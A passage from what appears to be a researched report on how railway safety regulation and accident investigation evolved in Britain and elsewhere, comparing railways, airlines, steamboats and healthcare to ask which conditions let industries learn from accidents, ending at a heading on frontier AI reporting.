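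The mix of accidents also suggests that signalling and brakes were not the only reason railways became safer. Collisions made up 34 of the 71 accidents (48 per cent) that inspectors investigated in 1856. In the ten years to 1901, according to Farnworth, they made up 60 per cent of all train accidents. The two counts cover different sets of accidents, so the rise may not be real. But if safer signalling and braking had produced most of the improvement, the share of collisions should have fallen. Other dangers, such as broken track and equipment, seem to have declined at least as fast as collisions.

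The inspectors wanted companies to improve their signalling, so signalling and inspection are not separate causes. The question is how much sooner companies installed better signals because of the inspectors. The answer will differ between new lines, where inspectors could insist, and old ones, where they could only advise.

Farr thought safety had improved mainly because fear of compensation claims had made companies vigilant. A company that killed a wealthy passenger might face a large claim from the family. Two bishops' lives might cost more than a whole carriage full of curates, as he put it, but they all travelled on the same train, so a company that protected the bishops also protected everyone else.

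The workers' experience supports him up to a point. Until 1897 companies owed injured workers little or nothing, and the workers' reported death rate fell much more slowly than the passengers'. But newspapers and inspectors also took an interest in passengers' safety, and a company could lose customers if its trains frightened them. Fear of compensation claims had also not been enough at Walton Junction.

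Galton put more weight on management. In his report for 1856 he argued that freedom from accidents depended on good internal discipline. He thought no outside authority could prevent accidents by prescribing methods, because every system had its own dangers and railway practice was still changing. He supported public inquiries because shareholders needed to know about directors' mistakes, which the directors were unlikely to expose themselves.

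His figures partly supported him. Some lines had gone six years without an accident while others had several, though all were under the same law and inspectors. Quiet lines had fewer chances of a collision, but the differences between companies show how far safety still depended on the people running the trains. Profitable companies could also afford better equipment and more staff.

### What evidence would separate the causes?

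The Armagh accident makes comparing the years on either side of 1889 a poor test of compulsion. That accident alone killed at least 78 people, while only 18 passengers died in accidents beyond their control in the whole of 1890. The Act cannot explain the difference, because the Board did not issue its order to the company responsible until November 1890.

Comparing early and late adopters should work better. Ireland is the natural case because its companies were far behind England's on brakes in 1889. If the Board's orders saved lives, casualties should have fallen faster in Ireland than in England after that year.

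The Hansard figures from 1913 show why this is hard to check. Subtracting Great Britain's figures from the United Kingdom's gives one passenger killed and 11 injured in Irish passenger-train collisions in 1875, and none killed and nine injured in 1912. Injuries in Great Britain fell by more than half over the same period, from 959 to 447, but one more Irish collision in either year could have changed the comparison completely. A useful comparison would need many years of Irish figures and a way of allowing for the Armagh disaster.

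Comparing junctions might give a clearer answer, because inspectors could ask for interlocking at new ones while companies left old ones unchanged. A historian could compare collisions at junctions that had passed an inspection with collisions at older junctions that belonged to the same company and had similar traffic. Management, profits and compensation bills would be the same for both groups, so any difference would come mostly from inspection. The historian could start with the accident reports and the companies' returns on interlocking.

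Similar comparisons could test the block system, which used the telegraph to keep trains a section apart. In 1856 the inspectors investigated 16 collisions between trains following each other. Galton wrote that collisions were much less frequent under the block system, though three accidents still happened on lines that used it. He did not say how many miles or trains each system covered, so his figures don't allow a fair comparison.

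### The United States

The United States offers a comparison with Britain because it had no national railway inspectors for most of the nineteenth century. Charles Francis Adams was a state regulator in Massachusetts when he published *Notes on Railroad Accidents* in 1879. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplings on all vehicles and power brakes that let the engine driver control the train. In 1910 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, power to investigate accidents, which the Board of Trade had been doing in Britain since 1840.

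American passengers were more likely to die than British ones. According to census figures given by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), 61 of the 269 million passengers carried in 1880 died from causes beyond their control. That is one in 4.4 million, about four times the British rate for 1877–81, even with the Tay Bridge deaths included. On Schooling's figures, the American risk was close to eight times the British one by about 1900.

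But Schooling warned that American journeys were longer, so each one exposed the passenger to danger for more time. Figures for New York State in Scientific American's *Railroads and their Accidents in New York* work out at 46 miles a journey in 1852, while Farr's average for Britain in the 1860s was 9.6 miles. Schooling also noted that the American returns did not clearly leave out careless passengers.

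Dividing deaths by distance makes the gap between Britain and America much smaller. According to the 1914 Hansard figures, 106 passengers died in the movement of trains in the United Kingdom in 1911. The American figure, for 1911–12, was 353. Schooling put passenger train-miles in 1900 at 220 million in Britain and 363.5 million in America. That works out to about one death per two million train-miles in Britain and one per million in America. The years do not match, and the deaths include passengers who died through their own carelessness, but a twofold gap is probably nearer the truth than an eightfold one.

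British companies also had more reason than American ones to pay for good signalling. In 1900 about fifty trains a day passed over an average mile of British line, compared with twelve in America. Trains on busy lines ran closer together, so they needed more protection. Each British signal box also protected about four times as many trains, and the traffic brought in more money to pay for it. The companies might have bought much of this equipment even without inspectors.

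According to the same Hansard figures, 390 railwaymen died in Britain and 3,282 in America. Per train mile, the American death rate was still up to four times as high. Yet America had required automatic couplings since 1893, while Britain's committee had rejected them for existing wagons. American railways used the same delaying tactics after 1893 as British companies did later, according to research that Esbester cites. So a stricter law on one danger did not make railway work safer overall in America than in Britain, and the reasons must include differences in traffic, trains and working methods as well as inspection.

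### How historians judge the inspectors

Historians' sharpest criticism concerns workers' safety. Esbester cites Henry Parris and Geoffrey Alderman on how companies successfully resisted new laws and on the links between companies and the Board's officials. He argues that officials and companies thought alike, so officials readily believed that companies could look after their own staff. Sir Arthur Yorke, the chief inspecting officer, retired in 1913 and became a director of the Great Western the following year. According to steamindex, Jack Simmons questioned how well even Tyler understood how harsh Victorian working conditions were.

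Unions went further, and one claimed in 1911 that railway officials controlled the Board. Esbester finds the evidence for such direct control dubious, and agrees with the historian Terry Gourvish that it would be an exaggeration to say the companies had captured their regulators. In a passage Esbester quotes from *Safety First* (1997), Mark Aldrich says the American industry's safety campaign gave railways "a shield to fend off increasingly expensive and intrusive government regulations".

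Inspectors criticised companies over passenger accidents despite their shared outlook. After the Clayton Tunnel and Walton Junction accidents, they explained how a practical remedy would have prevented each one. They rarely did the same when a shunter was crushed between two wagons, although Galton had described a safer coupling in 1857.

Inspection almost certainly saved passengers' lives, but the figures cannot show how many. Before 1880, it was one of several causes of a large improvement in safety, along with better track, experience and the fear of compensation claims. The best evidence of its effect comes from the companies that resisted longest. The Great Northern of Ireland went more than a decade without the automatic brake that Hutchinson had recommended, until the 1889 Act let the Board order the company to install one.

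## When did regulators begin to trust railway operators to manage safety?

Regulators began to formally rely on railway operators to manage safety in 1994, more than 150 years after the first inspections. Until then, inspectors had mostly approved new works and investigated accidents, as their Victorian predecessors had. Two crashes in the 1950s, at Harrow and Wealdstone and at Lewisham, together killed about 200 people. The reports on them hastened the spread of equipment that relayed signals to the driver's cab and could apply the brakes.

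### The operator makes its case

In 1994 the government was breaking up British Rail, the national railway, for sale to private companies. Under that year's Safety Case Regulations, anyone running trains, stations or track had to write a safety case and get it accepted. According to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the document had to show that the operator had the ability, will and means to work safely at all times.

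This moved the burden of proof to the operator from the inspector, who once had to find something wrong with a new line. A rule like this could have required the owners of the Tay Bridge to explain how it would withstand the wind. The operator remained responsible for its own methods, as Chamberlain had wanted.

New regulations in 2006 replaced safety cases with certificates. A train operator needs a safety certificate, a company that manages track and signals needs a safety authorisation, and London Underground, which does both, needs both. Each must have a safety management system, a set of arrangements for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. According to ORR's *Strategy for regulation of health and safety risks* (2016), an applicant must show how its system will manage the risks of its own work and keep improving over the certificate's five-year term.

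Inspectors also visit during those five years. ORR's *Our approach to Inspection* explains that they check whether the company is doing what it promised in writing and whether this controls the risks.

An incident in March 2015 shows why the visits are necessary. A steam-hauled excursion train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett Junction, in Wiltshire, and ran onto the junction about a minute after an express from Swansea had cleared it. The crew had switched off the equipment that should have stopped the train, to get round an earlier automatic brake application. Some crews on that locomotive almost certainly did so regularly. Cope, in *The Role of Accident Investigation at a Time of Improving Railway Safety*, adds that the operator had failed to adopt measures against this misuse or to make them work. The company's rules forbade the practice, so reading them would not have revealed it.

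### How RM3 works

ORR's inspectors judge safety management systems with the Risk Management Maturity Model, or RM3, which dates from 2011. *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019) sets out 26 criteria in five groups: leadership and policy (four), organisation and communication (seven), staff co-operation and competence (two), planning and controlling risks (eight), and monitoring and review (five). RM3 measures how well a company manages risk rather than how few accidents it has had, though incidents count as evidence.

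Each criterion has five levels, which ORR adapted from a model for judging software developers. The table shows what they mean for leadership.

| Level | General meaning | Leadership at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Uncoordinated and reactive | Nobody shows positive leadership on safety |
| 2. Managed | Each group works consistently, but groups differ | Some managers lead well, but the company does not develop the skill |
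| 3. Standardised | The whole company shares written processes | Managers rely on command and the rule book, with little flexibility |
| 4. Predictable | Managers can control variation and change | Leaders welcome ideas and take responsibility for results |
| 5. Excellence | The company keeps improving | Leaders look inside and outside the company for better ways to control risk |

An assessor interviews staff, reads documents and watches people work, then compares this evidence with the descriptions for each criterion and considers whether the evidence is consistent, plentiful, representative and recent. If the evidence for one criterion points to several levels, the assessor chooses the most common. ORR tells companies never to combine the 26 results into one overall level. A single score could hide a dangerous weakness behind good results elsewhere.

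*RM3 2019* (Galloway, 2020), a training course for ORR, uses the imaginary Mid-Fens Railway as an exercise. The railway reaches level 3 for managing change because its process is clear and its staff understand their roles. It reaches only level 2 for internal communication because some employees receive regular updates about a change while others hear nothing. In another part of the exercise, a manager hires drivers from a large company without auditing how it trains them, because "There had never been a problem".

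Actual results vary just as much. By 2016, some passenger train operators had reached excellence on more than half of the criteria. Network Rail, which manages the main-line track and signals, was mostly at levels 2 and 3, though its results on individual criteria ranged from ad hoc to excellent. In 2024–25, according to ORR's *Annex RM3 diagrams*, written safety management systems on heritage and minor railways ranged from level 1 to level 4.

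### Does a high score mean fewer inspections?

Inspectors use the model's results to target weak areas, so a company's strong areas may get less attention. But ORR does not promise, in the model or in its strategy, to inspect high-scoring companies less often. It gave every passenger train operator a supervision programme, including those with mostly excellent results.

There is a reasonable case for rewarding high scores. As Galloway points out, everyone's performance varies. A company that normally works well above the legal minimum will probably still be above it on a bad day, while one that only just complies will fall below it.

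RM3 depends on companies being frank about their weaknesses. ORR says it is "not an audit or compliance tool", and companies do not have to use it. In the presentation *RM3*, Ablitt (2019), one of ORR's deputy directors, left open whether the assessments should influence compliance and enforcement decisions, and asked how ORR could protect open use of the model if they did. If a good score brought lighter treatment, managers would have a reason to hide the problems the assessment is meant to find.

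### Why investigation became a separate job

On 5 October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, recommended an independent body to investigate railway accidents. According to RAIB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he also recommended a separate body to set the industry's standards, and a safety regulator that remained independent.

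A regulator that investigates an accident may have to judge its own work, because it may have contributed to the accident by approving a bad design or missing a weakness during a visit. Even an honest report may then fail to convince the public. This problem existed by 1880, when Yolland sat on the court of inquiry into the Tay Bridge, which his colleague Hutchinson had approved. Safety cases made the problem worse because they required officials to accept an operator's whole approach to safety, so almost any accident could call their judgement into question.

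Witnesses may also tell a separate investigator more. ORR can prosecute companies and individuals, while the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), set up on Cullen's recommendation, investigates without assigning blame. A driver who has made a mistake has less to fear from explaining it to RAIB than to ORR.

RAIB started work on 17 October 2005, six years after Ladbroke Grove. Four more train accidents killed 28 people in between. RAIB must investigate any collision or derailment that kills someone, seriously injures five or more people or causes extensive damage, as well as near misses that could easily have been as serious. In 2025 it received 488 notifications and began 16 full investigations.

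RAIB's reports take much longer than the Victorian ones did. Those published in 2025 took 11.7 months on average, while Tyler finished his report on Abbots Ripton in 33 days. RAIB can issue urgent advice before it finishes a report. After a train hit a landslip at Shap, in Cumbria, in November 2025, RAIB warned within weeks that lineside monitoring equipment might not detect some slope failures.

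Like the Victorian inspectors, RAIB can only make recommendations, but companies must now respond to them. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), recipients have three months to set out their plans. ORR must make sure that railway companies consider each recommendation and act where necessary, and it must tell RAIB what the companies did or why they did nothing.

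RAIB can also make recommendations to the regulator, ORR. It made one after a train struck a person at Eden Park station, in south-east London, in 2020. That recommendation was still open when RAIB published its list of recommendations in June 2026 (RAIB, 2026).

### The modern record

Office of Rail and Road figures show a large fall in railway deaths, excluding trespassers and suicides. The rates below are these deaths divided by journeys on main-line and metro railways.

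| Year | People killed | Journeys | Deaths per million journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 69 | 1.26 billion | 0.055 |
| 1992–93 | 39 | 1.56 billion | 0.025 |
| 2014–15 | 14 | 2.96 billion | 0.005 |

The rate fell by about 8 per cent a year before the safety case rules and about 7 per cent a year afterwards, so there is no sign that the rules sped up the improvement. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three single years and the last count of journeys leaves out the smaller metros. The rules may have helped to sustain the improvement after the easier gains had been made, but better equipment also helped. In the 1980s about 20 people a year died falling from moving trains, until an official investigation led to better doors and locks. From 1999, new regulations required equipment at junction signals that could stop a train passing a red light.

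Train accidents that kill several people have become rare. Cope found in 2017 that the main line had not had one since RAIB began work. That run ended in August 2020, when a derailment at Carmont, in north-east Scotland, killed three people. A tram overturned at Croydon in November 2016, killing seven people.

Track workers are safer too. By 2024 they had about 60 per cent fewer near misses than in 2018–19, according to RAIB's *Annual Report for 2024* (2025). Network Rail had almost stopped relying on unassisted lookouts to warn people working beside moving trains, and had moved much of the work to lines closed to traffic.

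### Lessons lost

The same report identified a "lack, or loss, of learning" in several parts of the industry. Its clearest example is Spital Junction, near Peterborough. In April 2022 a train took a 30 mph turn there at about 76 mph. The sideways force on a curve rises with the square of the speed, so the force was more than six times what it would have been at the limit, and some wheels probably lifted off the rails. Thirteen months later another train took the junction at 66 mph.

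Both drivers had seen a signal change to green as they approached. They misread the indicator showing that their route turned off the main line, and accelerated as if they were going straight on. The trains belonged to different companies, Lumo and Grand Central, and Network Rail ran the track. RAIB concluded that neither Network Rail nor the line's train operators had controlled the risk effectively, even after the first incident.

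Four similar incidents followed elsewhere between September 2024 and December 2025, two of them at the same junction near Grantham. In June 2026, four of the recommendations from Spital were still open.

Other lessons had faded over a longer time. In May 2023 passengers at Clapham Common forced their way out of a train that had stopped partly in the platform. London Underground may have forgotten what it learned from a similar incident at Holland Park ten years earlier. In 2024 a pram rolled into a moving train at Banbury, much as a wheelchair and a pushchair had rolled off platforms at two other stations in 2013.

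The historian Esbester suggests that the industry has the knowledge but has forgotten it. His project has added records of nearly 70,000 historic worker accidents to a public database, partly for today's safety managers. The database could help with lessons like the one from Holland Park. It would not have helped at Spital, where everyone concerned could remember the first incident but it was hard to get several companies to act on it.

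### The recommendations still open

In April 2026 Baroness Blake, answering for the government, told the House of Lords that 117 of RAIB's more than 1,800 recommendations were outstanding (Hansard, 2026). Lord Pack, who had asked the question, said that some of the outstanding ones dated back to 2008.

That date now needs correcting. The latest list available to him was from May 2025 (RAIB, 2025). In the June 2026 list, the only item from 2008 concerns a freight train collision at Leigh-on-Sea, and RAIB marks it as implemented during 2025. The collision happened in 2008, but the report came out in 2009. The oldest items still open come from two accidents in 2011.

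Most of the open recommendations are much newer. RAIB made 219 recommendations between 2021 and 2025, and about 96 of them were still open at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report for 2025*. Some need research or new equipment, so a recent recommendation that is still open does not prove neglect.

The old recommendations are harder to excuse. Lord Pack said the Department for Transport had told him that ORR was responsible for getting action on the list, while ORR had disclaimed responsibility for part of it. When another peer asked whose job it was to clear the backlog, Baroness Blake defended the process without naming anyone. ORR probably disclaimed part of the list because it follows up recommendations to railway companies, while public bodies outside its supervision answer directly to RAIB. The four oldest open recommendations, all from 2011, are with government bodies of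 this kind, two with the Department for Transport and two with the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator.

ORR can close an RAIB recommendation even if the company has a good reason for doing nothing. After two passenger trains collided at Salisbury in 2021, RAIB asked Network Rail to reconsider its decision not to apply a newer design standard to existing equipment for stopping trains at red signals. Network Rail replied that changing the whole network would not be reasonably practicable, and that it would upgrade old equipment at suitable opportunities, such as renewals. ORR examined the costs and benefits and closed the recommendation, but RAIB remains concerned about the risk. Similarly, the Board of Trade's newer requirements had not applied to old junctions.

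Lord Tunnicliffe defended such refusals in the Lords debate. He argued that carrying out every recommendation could become "infinitely expensive", and that operators should aim to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Money spent on a rare danger cannot be spent on a more common one. But the company that would have to pay also supplies much of the evidence about what is practicable, so someone else needs to check that evidence.

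### A different kind of supervision

Since 1994, regulators have trusted operators to choose how they control risks, but there is no good evidence that supervision has become lighter. A Victorian company needed approval once and could then run its trains largely as it liked. A modern operator has to keep showing the regulator that its methods work, and the regulator can order changes and prosecute.

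A good record could not remove much of this supervision. *Making Best Use of Data and Intelligence in Determining Regulatory Activities* (Stimpson, 2024) lists work that ORR must do whatever a company's results. It must test parts of each major operator's safety management system during the life of the certificate, carry out mandatory investigations and follow up RAIB's recommendations. Inspectors have more choice about their other visits, which they direct towards the greatest risks. ORR had to reform how it made that choice because senior inspectors were relying too much on their own judgement without clear evidence.

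Accident records are also a weak basis for trust when accidents are rare. If fatal train accidents happened at random, three times a decade on average, about one decade in twenty would still pass without any. RAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Hall, warned in 2026 that "an absence of high-consequence accidents is not necessarily an indication of safety", and hoped the industry would apply this to trains speeding through junctions.

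The better test of operators is whether they find their own weaknesses before an inspector does or an accident exposes them. An investigator retiring from RAIB after 17 years wrote in the magazine RAIL that, in many cases, managers had not fully appreciated a relatively obvious weakness in their defences. Skinner (2018), in *Monitoring and review lifting the quality of risk control*, asked why ORR was finding basic compliance failures that the infrastructure manager's own checks should have caught. ORR has little reason to inspect less while it keeps finding such failures.

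## Which conditions made learning from accidents work?

Railways across Britain changed their signals after the Abbots Ripton accident, but after the Clayton Tunnel accident the company involved ignored the inspector's main recommendation. Both accidents had an expert inquiry and a practical remedy, so those two conditions are not enough for incident-driven learning, which means improving safety by investigating failures and changing practice across an industry.

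Seven conditions help explain why some lessons spread and others did not. The table gives a test for each condition that an outsider could apply to any industry. Some of the railway examples show what happened when a condition was missing.

| Condition | Test for an outsider | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents are frequent enough to teach and limited enough to survive | Has the industry had several similar accidents in ten years, and could it and the public recover from the worst likely one? | Inspectors investigated 71 accidents in 1856, and the network kept running. |
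| Companies cannot easily hide accidents | Do the companies' reports match a record they do not control? | Death certificates showed 797 railway deaths in 1868, but the return based on company reports showed about 150. |
| Someone can trace the cause | Can a second expert reach the same conclusion from the evidence, or reproduce the failure? | Hutchinson repeated the climb at Armagh and found that the engine could manage it. |
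| The investigator is expert and independent, and has access | Can a qualified person who does not answer to the company inspect the site, question staff and demand documents? | From 1871 inspectors could summon managers and require their papers. |
| Someone publishes the findings | Can a rival company read the evidence and conclusions without asking permission? | Accident reports went to Parliament from 1853, many with witnesses' statements. |
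| A remedy found in one place works in others and stays valid | Has the remedy worked at other companies, and after equipment changed? | The block system that Tyler wanted at Clayton Tunnel in 1861 still suited passenger lines everywhere in 1889. |
| Someone has a motive or a legal duty to act | What does a company lose by ignoring the findings, and who makes sure that it does? | The Great Northern of Ireland went without the brake Hutchinson recommended in 1878 until the Board of Trade ordered it in 1890. |

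These conditions come from railway history, so the same history cannot prove them. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet) reviews research on how companies in several other industries learn from failure, using the three headings in its title. Most of the conditions in the table concern opportunity or ability. Only the last concerns motivation, which the company lacked at Walton Junction.

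### Learning from other companies' accidents

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 to see whether a company's learning depended on how its accident rate compared with its target. Railroads benefited more from their own experience when the two rates were close, and more from other railroads' experience when they were far apart. They suggest that a company near its target makes small adjustments to what it already does, while one far from it searches more widely. A railroad near its target may therefore pay too little attention to other railroads' accidents.

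*My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), a later study by the same two researchers, describes four ways these railroads could learn from accidents. A railroad could analyse its own accident, copy another company's response, adopt an outside agency's recommendation, or follow a rule that regulators based on a pattern of accidents across the industry. The railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and they did so through recommendations and rules. This is good evidence for having an outside investigator, although it comes from the same industry and years as the earlier study.

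*No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011, finds that monitoring by industry-wide bodies affected how fast individual airlines learned from failures.

The kind of accident matters too. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, examined 1,346 accidents and serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied they were with the formula

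diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores zero. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. A one-standard-deviation difference in variety (0.23) was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. The benefit was mainly among airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

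An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents his company had within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Either accident alone would have looked like individual carelessness, but the two together led the airline to notice that its staff were rushing because it put so much weight on leaving on time.

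### How much of this learning is real?

Some of these results may be produced by the statistical method. Researchers often try to predict a company's next failure from its total successes and failures so far. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests this method on random data, in which each event had a 1 per cent chance of failure whatever had happened before. The method regularly found strong evidence of learning, although the data contained none.

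The reason is easiest to see when the events are divided into groups with the same number of earlier failures. Each group is a run of successes that ends with a failure, because the next failure starts a new group. Within a group, the failure always comes when the count of successes is highest, so success appears to make failure more likely. But the overall risk is not rising, so the method can fit the data only by estimating that past failures bring the risk back down, which looks like learning.

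The same work applied the method to American liver transplants. It found apparent learning in the real records, but about twice as much in a random version of them. A better method looks at the operations just after a death. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at that hospital was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day, on a base of about 1.2 per cent. So there was no sign that hospitals learned from the deaths.

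*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the 2007 railroad study and the 2002 airline study among those that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute them. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result is probably less affected by the problem, because it concerns the mix of causes and counts only the previous three years. Claims that companies learn simply by having more accidents deserve more doubt.

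### Can near misses take the place of accidents?

Airlines now have few accidents to learn from. *Understanding and navigating aviation accidents before they happen* (Roca and Braithwaite, 2026) gives the 2024 rate as 1.13 accidents per million flights. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would have one accident about every nine years. To keep improving, it has to learn from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

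A near miss can reveal as much as an accident if investigators ask what prevented the harm. In June 2016 a train approached a track worker at Shawford, in Hampshire, at about 85 mph. The worker did not react to the usual two-tone horn, so the driver switched to repeated blasts of a single tone, and the man got clear just in time. The horn was the last defence and it worked, whereas only luck kept the trains apart at Wootton Bassett. Cope argues that investigating near misses like Shawford taught RAIB the same lessons as a fatal accident would have.

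But companies often miss the warning. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used American airline data from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, an airline learned when the event belonged to a recognised category that had caused accidents before. So airlines learned much less from near misses involving new dangers than from those involving dangers they already knew about.

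A risky habit can look like skill until it causes an accident. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines jet landed at Burbank, California, after a steep, fast approach that had worked before on the short runway. This time the jet went through a fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station.

A count of near misses is not enough to establish how dangerous a place is. In one month of surveillance at four American airports, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times, and none collided. Atlanta had 21 of these cases and Memphis had five. But Memphis had one for every 3,300 occasions when aircraft came near each other, compared with one for every 12,000 at Atlanta. The higher rate could mean that Memphis was more dangerous, or that its staff were good at handling planes close together. With five cases at Memphis, the difference could also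 be due to chance.

Someone therefore has to interpret the reports. Carl Macrae studied safety investigators inside airlines. In *The invisible work of risk management*, published in Risk and Regulation, he writes that a medium or large airline may receive tens of thousands of reports a year, about anything from a misheard call sign to a lost tool. The investigators he studied put little faith in formal scores for severity and likelihood. They look for gaps in what the airline understands and controls, then question the people who do the work and senior managers.

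Reporting without this kind of follow-up may achieve little. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* says that reviews have consistently found little evidence that hospitals' incident reporting systems made patients safer.

### Steamboat boilers

Boiler explosions on American steamboats were frequent, deadly and impossible to hide, but people were slow to prevent them. In 1838 Congress required regular boiler inspections, though the law did not specify which tests inspectors should use. In 1852 Congress set up a stronger federal inspection system, with pressure tests for boilers and licences for engineers and pilots.

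The explosions continued. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana blew up on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people, and Congress changed the law again in 1871. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, counts all three Acts among regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harm. It argues that such laws succeed only if they provide technical expertise, central oversight and a way to keep up with the technology.

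Calling the 1852 Act a failure may be too harsh, since a law can prevent many explosions without preventing all of them. Judging it would require comparing explosions per voyage before and after 1852, with some allowance for better boilers. The steamboat explosions do show that frequent, visible disasters are not enough for learning from accidents to work. Passengers could see that boilers were exploding, but an inspector could not learn from this which boiler was about to explode, nor did it give him the power to stop the boat.

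### What air accident investigators contribute

Britain held its first formal air accident investigation in 1912, two years after its first fatal aeroplane accident. In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Macrae (2021) proposes air accident investigators as a model for dealing with failures of AI. They are nicknamed "tin kickers" because they pick through wreckage. Macrae contrasts them with the Blade Runners of science fiction, who secretly hunt down and destroy rogue androids.

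Tin kickers differ from Blade Runners in four ways. They examine the whole system, including the regulator, instead of looking for one faulty individual. They try to prevent the next accident and assign no blame, whereas Blade Runners punish. They ask why breaking a rule made sense at the time, rather than whether someone broke it. And they involve everyone affected by the accident instead of working in secret, though they keep the final say over the findings. Tyler had worked in much the same way at Clayton Tunnel, when he gave more weight to the company's system than to the signalmen's mistakes.

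International rules support part of this model. ATSB's *Aviation safety investigation in Australia* says that Australia's transport investigators do not work towards regulatory or criminal action, in line with an annex to the 1944 convention on civil aviation. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Investigating aircraft accidents, incidents* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organisation requires investigators to be independent of regulators. Britain separated RAIB from ORR for the same reason.

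Investigating without blame can conflict with publishing everything. Witnesses may speak more freely in what health officials call a "safe space", which restricts who can learn what they said. Supporters argue that safer care for everyone outweighs an injured patient's right to the whole truth. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* points out that nobody has shown that safe spaces make care safer. An investigator could publish the causes and the remedy without publishing every interview, but other companies would find it harder to check the reasoning.

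In 2016, England set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch to try to bring the transport model into its health service. *How can specialist investigation agencies inform system-wide learning for patient safety?* (Crompton, Waring and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 of the branch's staff and 14 outsiders between 2019 and 2021. One investigator said that hospital staff relaxed when they heard that the branch was not a regulator. But the investigators had no agreed method, and some relied on "hunches" to infer a problem across the health service from one patient's case.

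At the time, nobody had a clear duty to check whether hospitals followed the branch's recommendations. Some outsiders thought only a body with "teeth" could make hospitals follow them. The branch's own leaders helped design the study, so it is unlikely to exaggerate the problems. In 2023 the government replaced the branch with a fully independent body.

Car companies have also been free to disregard investigators. According to Macrae, Tesla did not acknowledge the federal recommendations made after a fatal 2016 crash involving its driver-assistance system. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed someone, the company promised a safety management system within five years.

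### Fifty years to fit a safety device

American railroads show that an industry can ignore an expert, independent investigator for a long time, even one that publishes everything. After a head-on collision killed four people, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major accidents, urged the federal railroad regulator in 1970 to study automatic train control. Such a system stops a train that passes a red signal or goes too fast. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporters at the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, traced what happened after that recommendation.

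Congress made positive train control compulsory on most major lines in October 2008, a month after a driver who was texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. The railroads had until the end of 2015 to install it, but they lobbied for more time, and two months before the deadline Congress gave them until 2018, with extensions to 2020. In December 2017 a passenger train that the system would have slowed took a 30 mph curve in Washington State at 80 mph and fell onto a motorway, killing three people.

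Railroads finished the work in 2020. Investigators counted 154 accidents over those fifty years that the system could have prevented, and those accidents killed more than 300 people and injured 6,800. The industry blamed the delay on the complexity and scale of the technology. That explains some of the delay, since no such system was ready in 1970, but parts of the technology existed by 2008.

Replacing worn rails required no new invention. After a derailment in Kentucky in 1980, the investigators asked the regulator to limit how much wear a rail could have before a railroad replaced it. A study that the regulator sponsored in 1998 found that limits would improve safety, but the regulator set none. In 2021 a passenger train derailed on worn track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The limits proposed in the 1980s would have required the railroad to replace the worn rail.

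Murphy and colleagues found that the regulator had fully carried out only five of the 81 recommendations it received between 2015 and 2024. Some of the rest were recent, and the regulator says it is acting or planning to act on more than 70 per cent of those still open. Even so, its completion rate was the lowest of any agency in the transport department.

This record seems to conflict with Dahlin and Baum's finding that recommendations helped railroads learn between 1975 and 2001. Both could be true if companies adopted the cheaper recommendations and resisted the expensive ones. After Abbots Ripton, British companies similarly changed their signals quickly but took years to fit better brakes.

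### Which conditions are necessary?

Learning from accidents seems to work only when companies have a motive or a duty to act. Without one, American railroads put off automatic train control for decades despite good investigators, published reports and a clear remedy. Many British companies adopted the block system before the law required it in 1889, so the duty does not have to be legal. But in both countries, the companies that held out acted only when the law made them.

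Someone able to change things also has to know about the accident and understand enough of the cause to find a remedy. They do not always need a full explanation. Keeping signals at danger would have made a frozen signal safer even if nobody understood exactly how the snow had jammed it. For an industry to learn, the remedy must also work at companies other than the one where the accident happened.

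Frequent accidents help with learning but are not essential. Airlines have kept learning despite having very few, because they also study near misses, though they tend to overlook dangers they do not recognise. An independent investigator seems very helpful, especially for carrying lessons from one company to another. Companies can sometimes learn without one, and one airline found for itself that its staff were rushing.

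The evidence on publication is thin. None of these studies separates the effect of publishing a report from the effect of a good investigator writing it. They also do not test how long a remedy stays valid when technology changes quickly, since railways and airliners change slowly enough for an old lesson to remain useful for decades.

Accidents must also be small enough to survive, because someone has to remain to apply the lesson. We cannot tell from the studies how small, because they cover only industries that survived their accidents.

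## What must frontier AI developers report, and who investigates?

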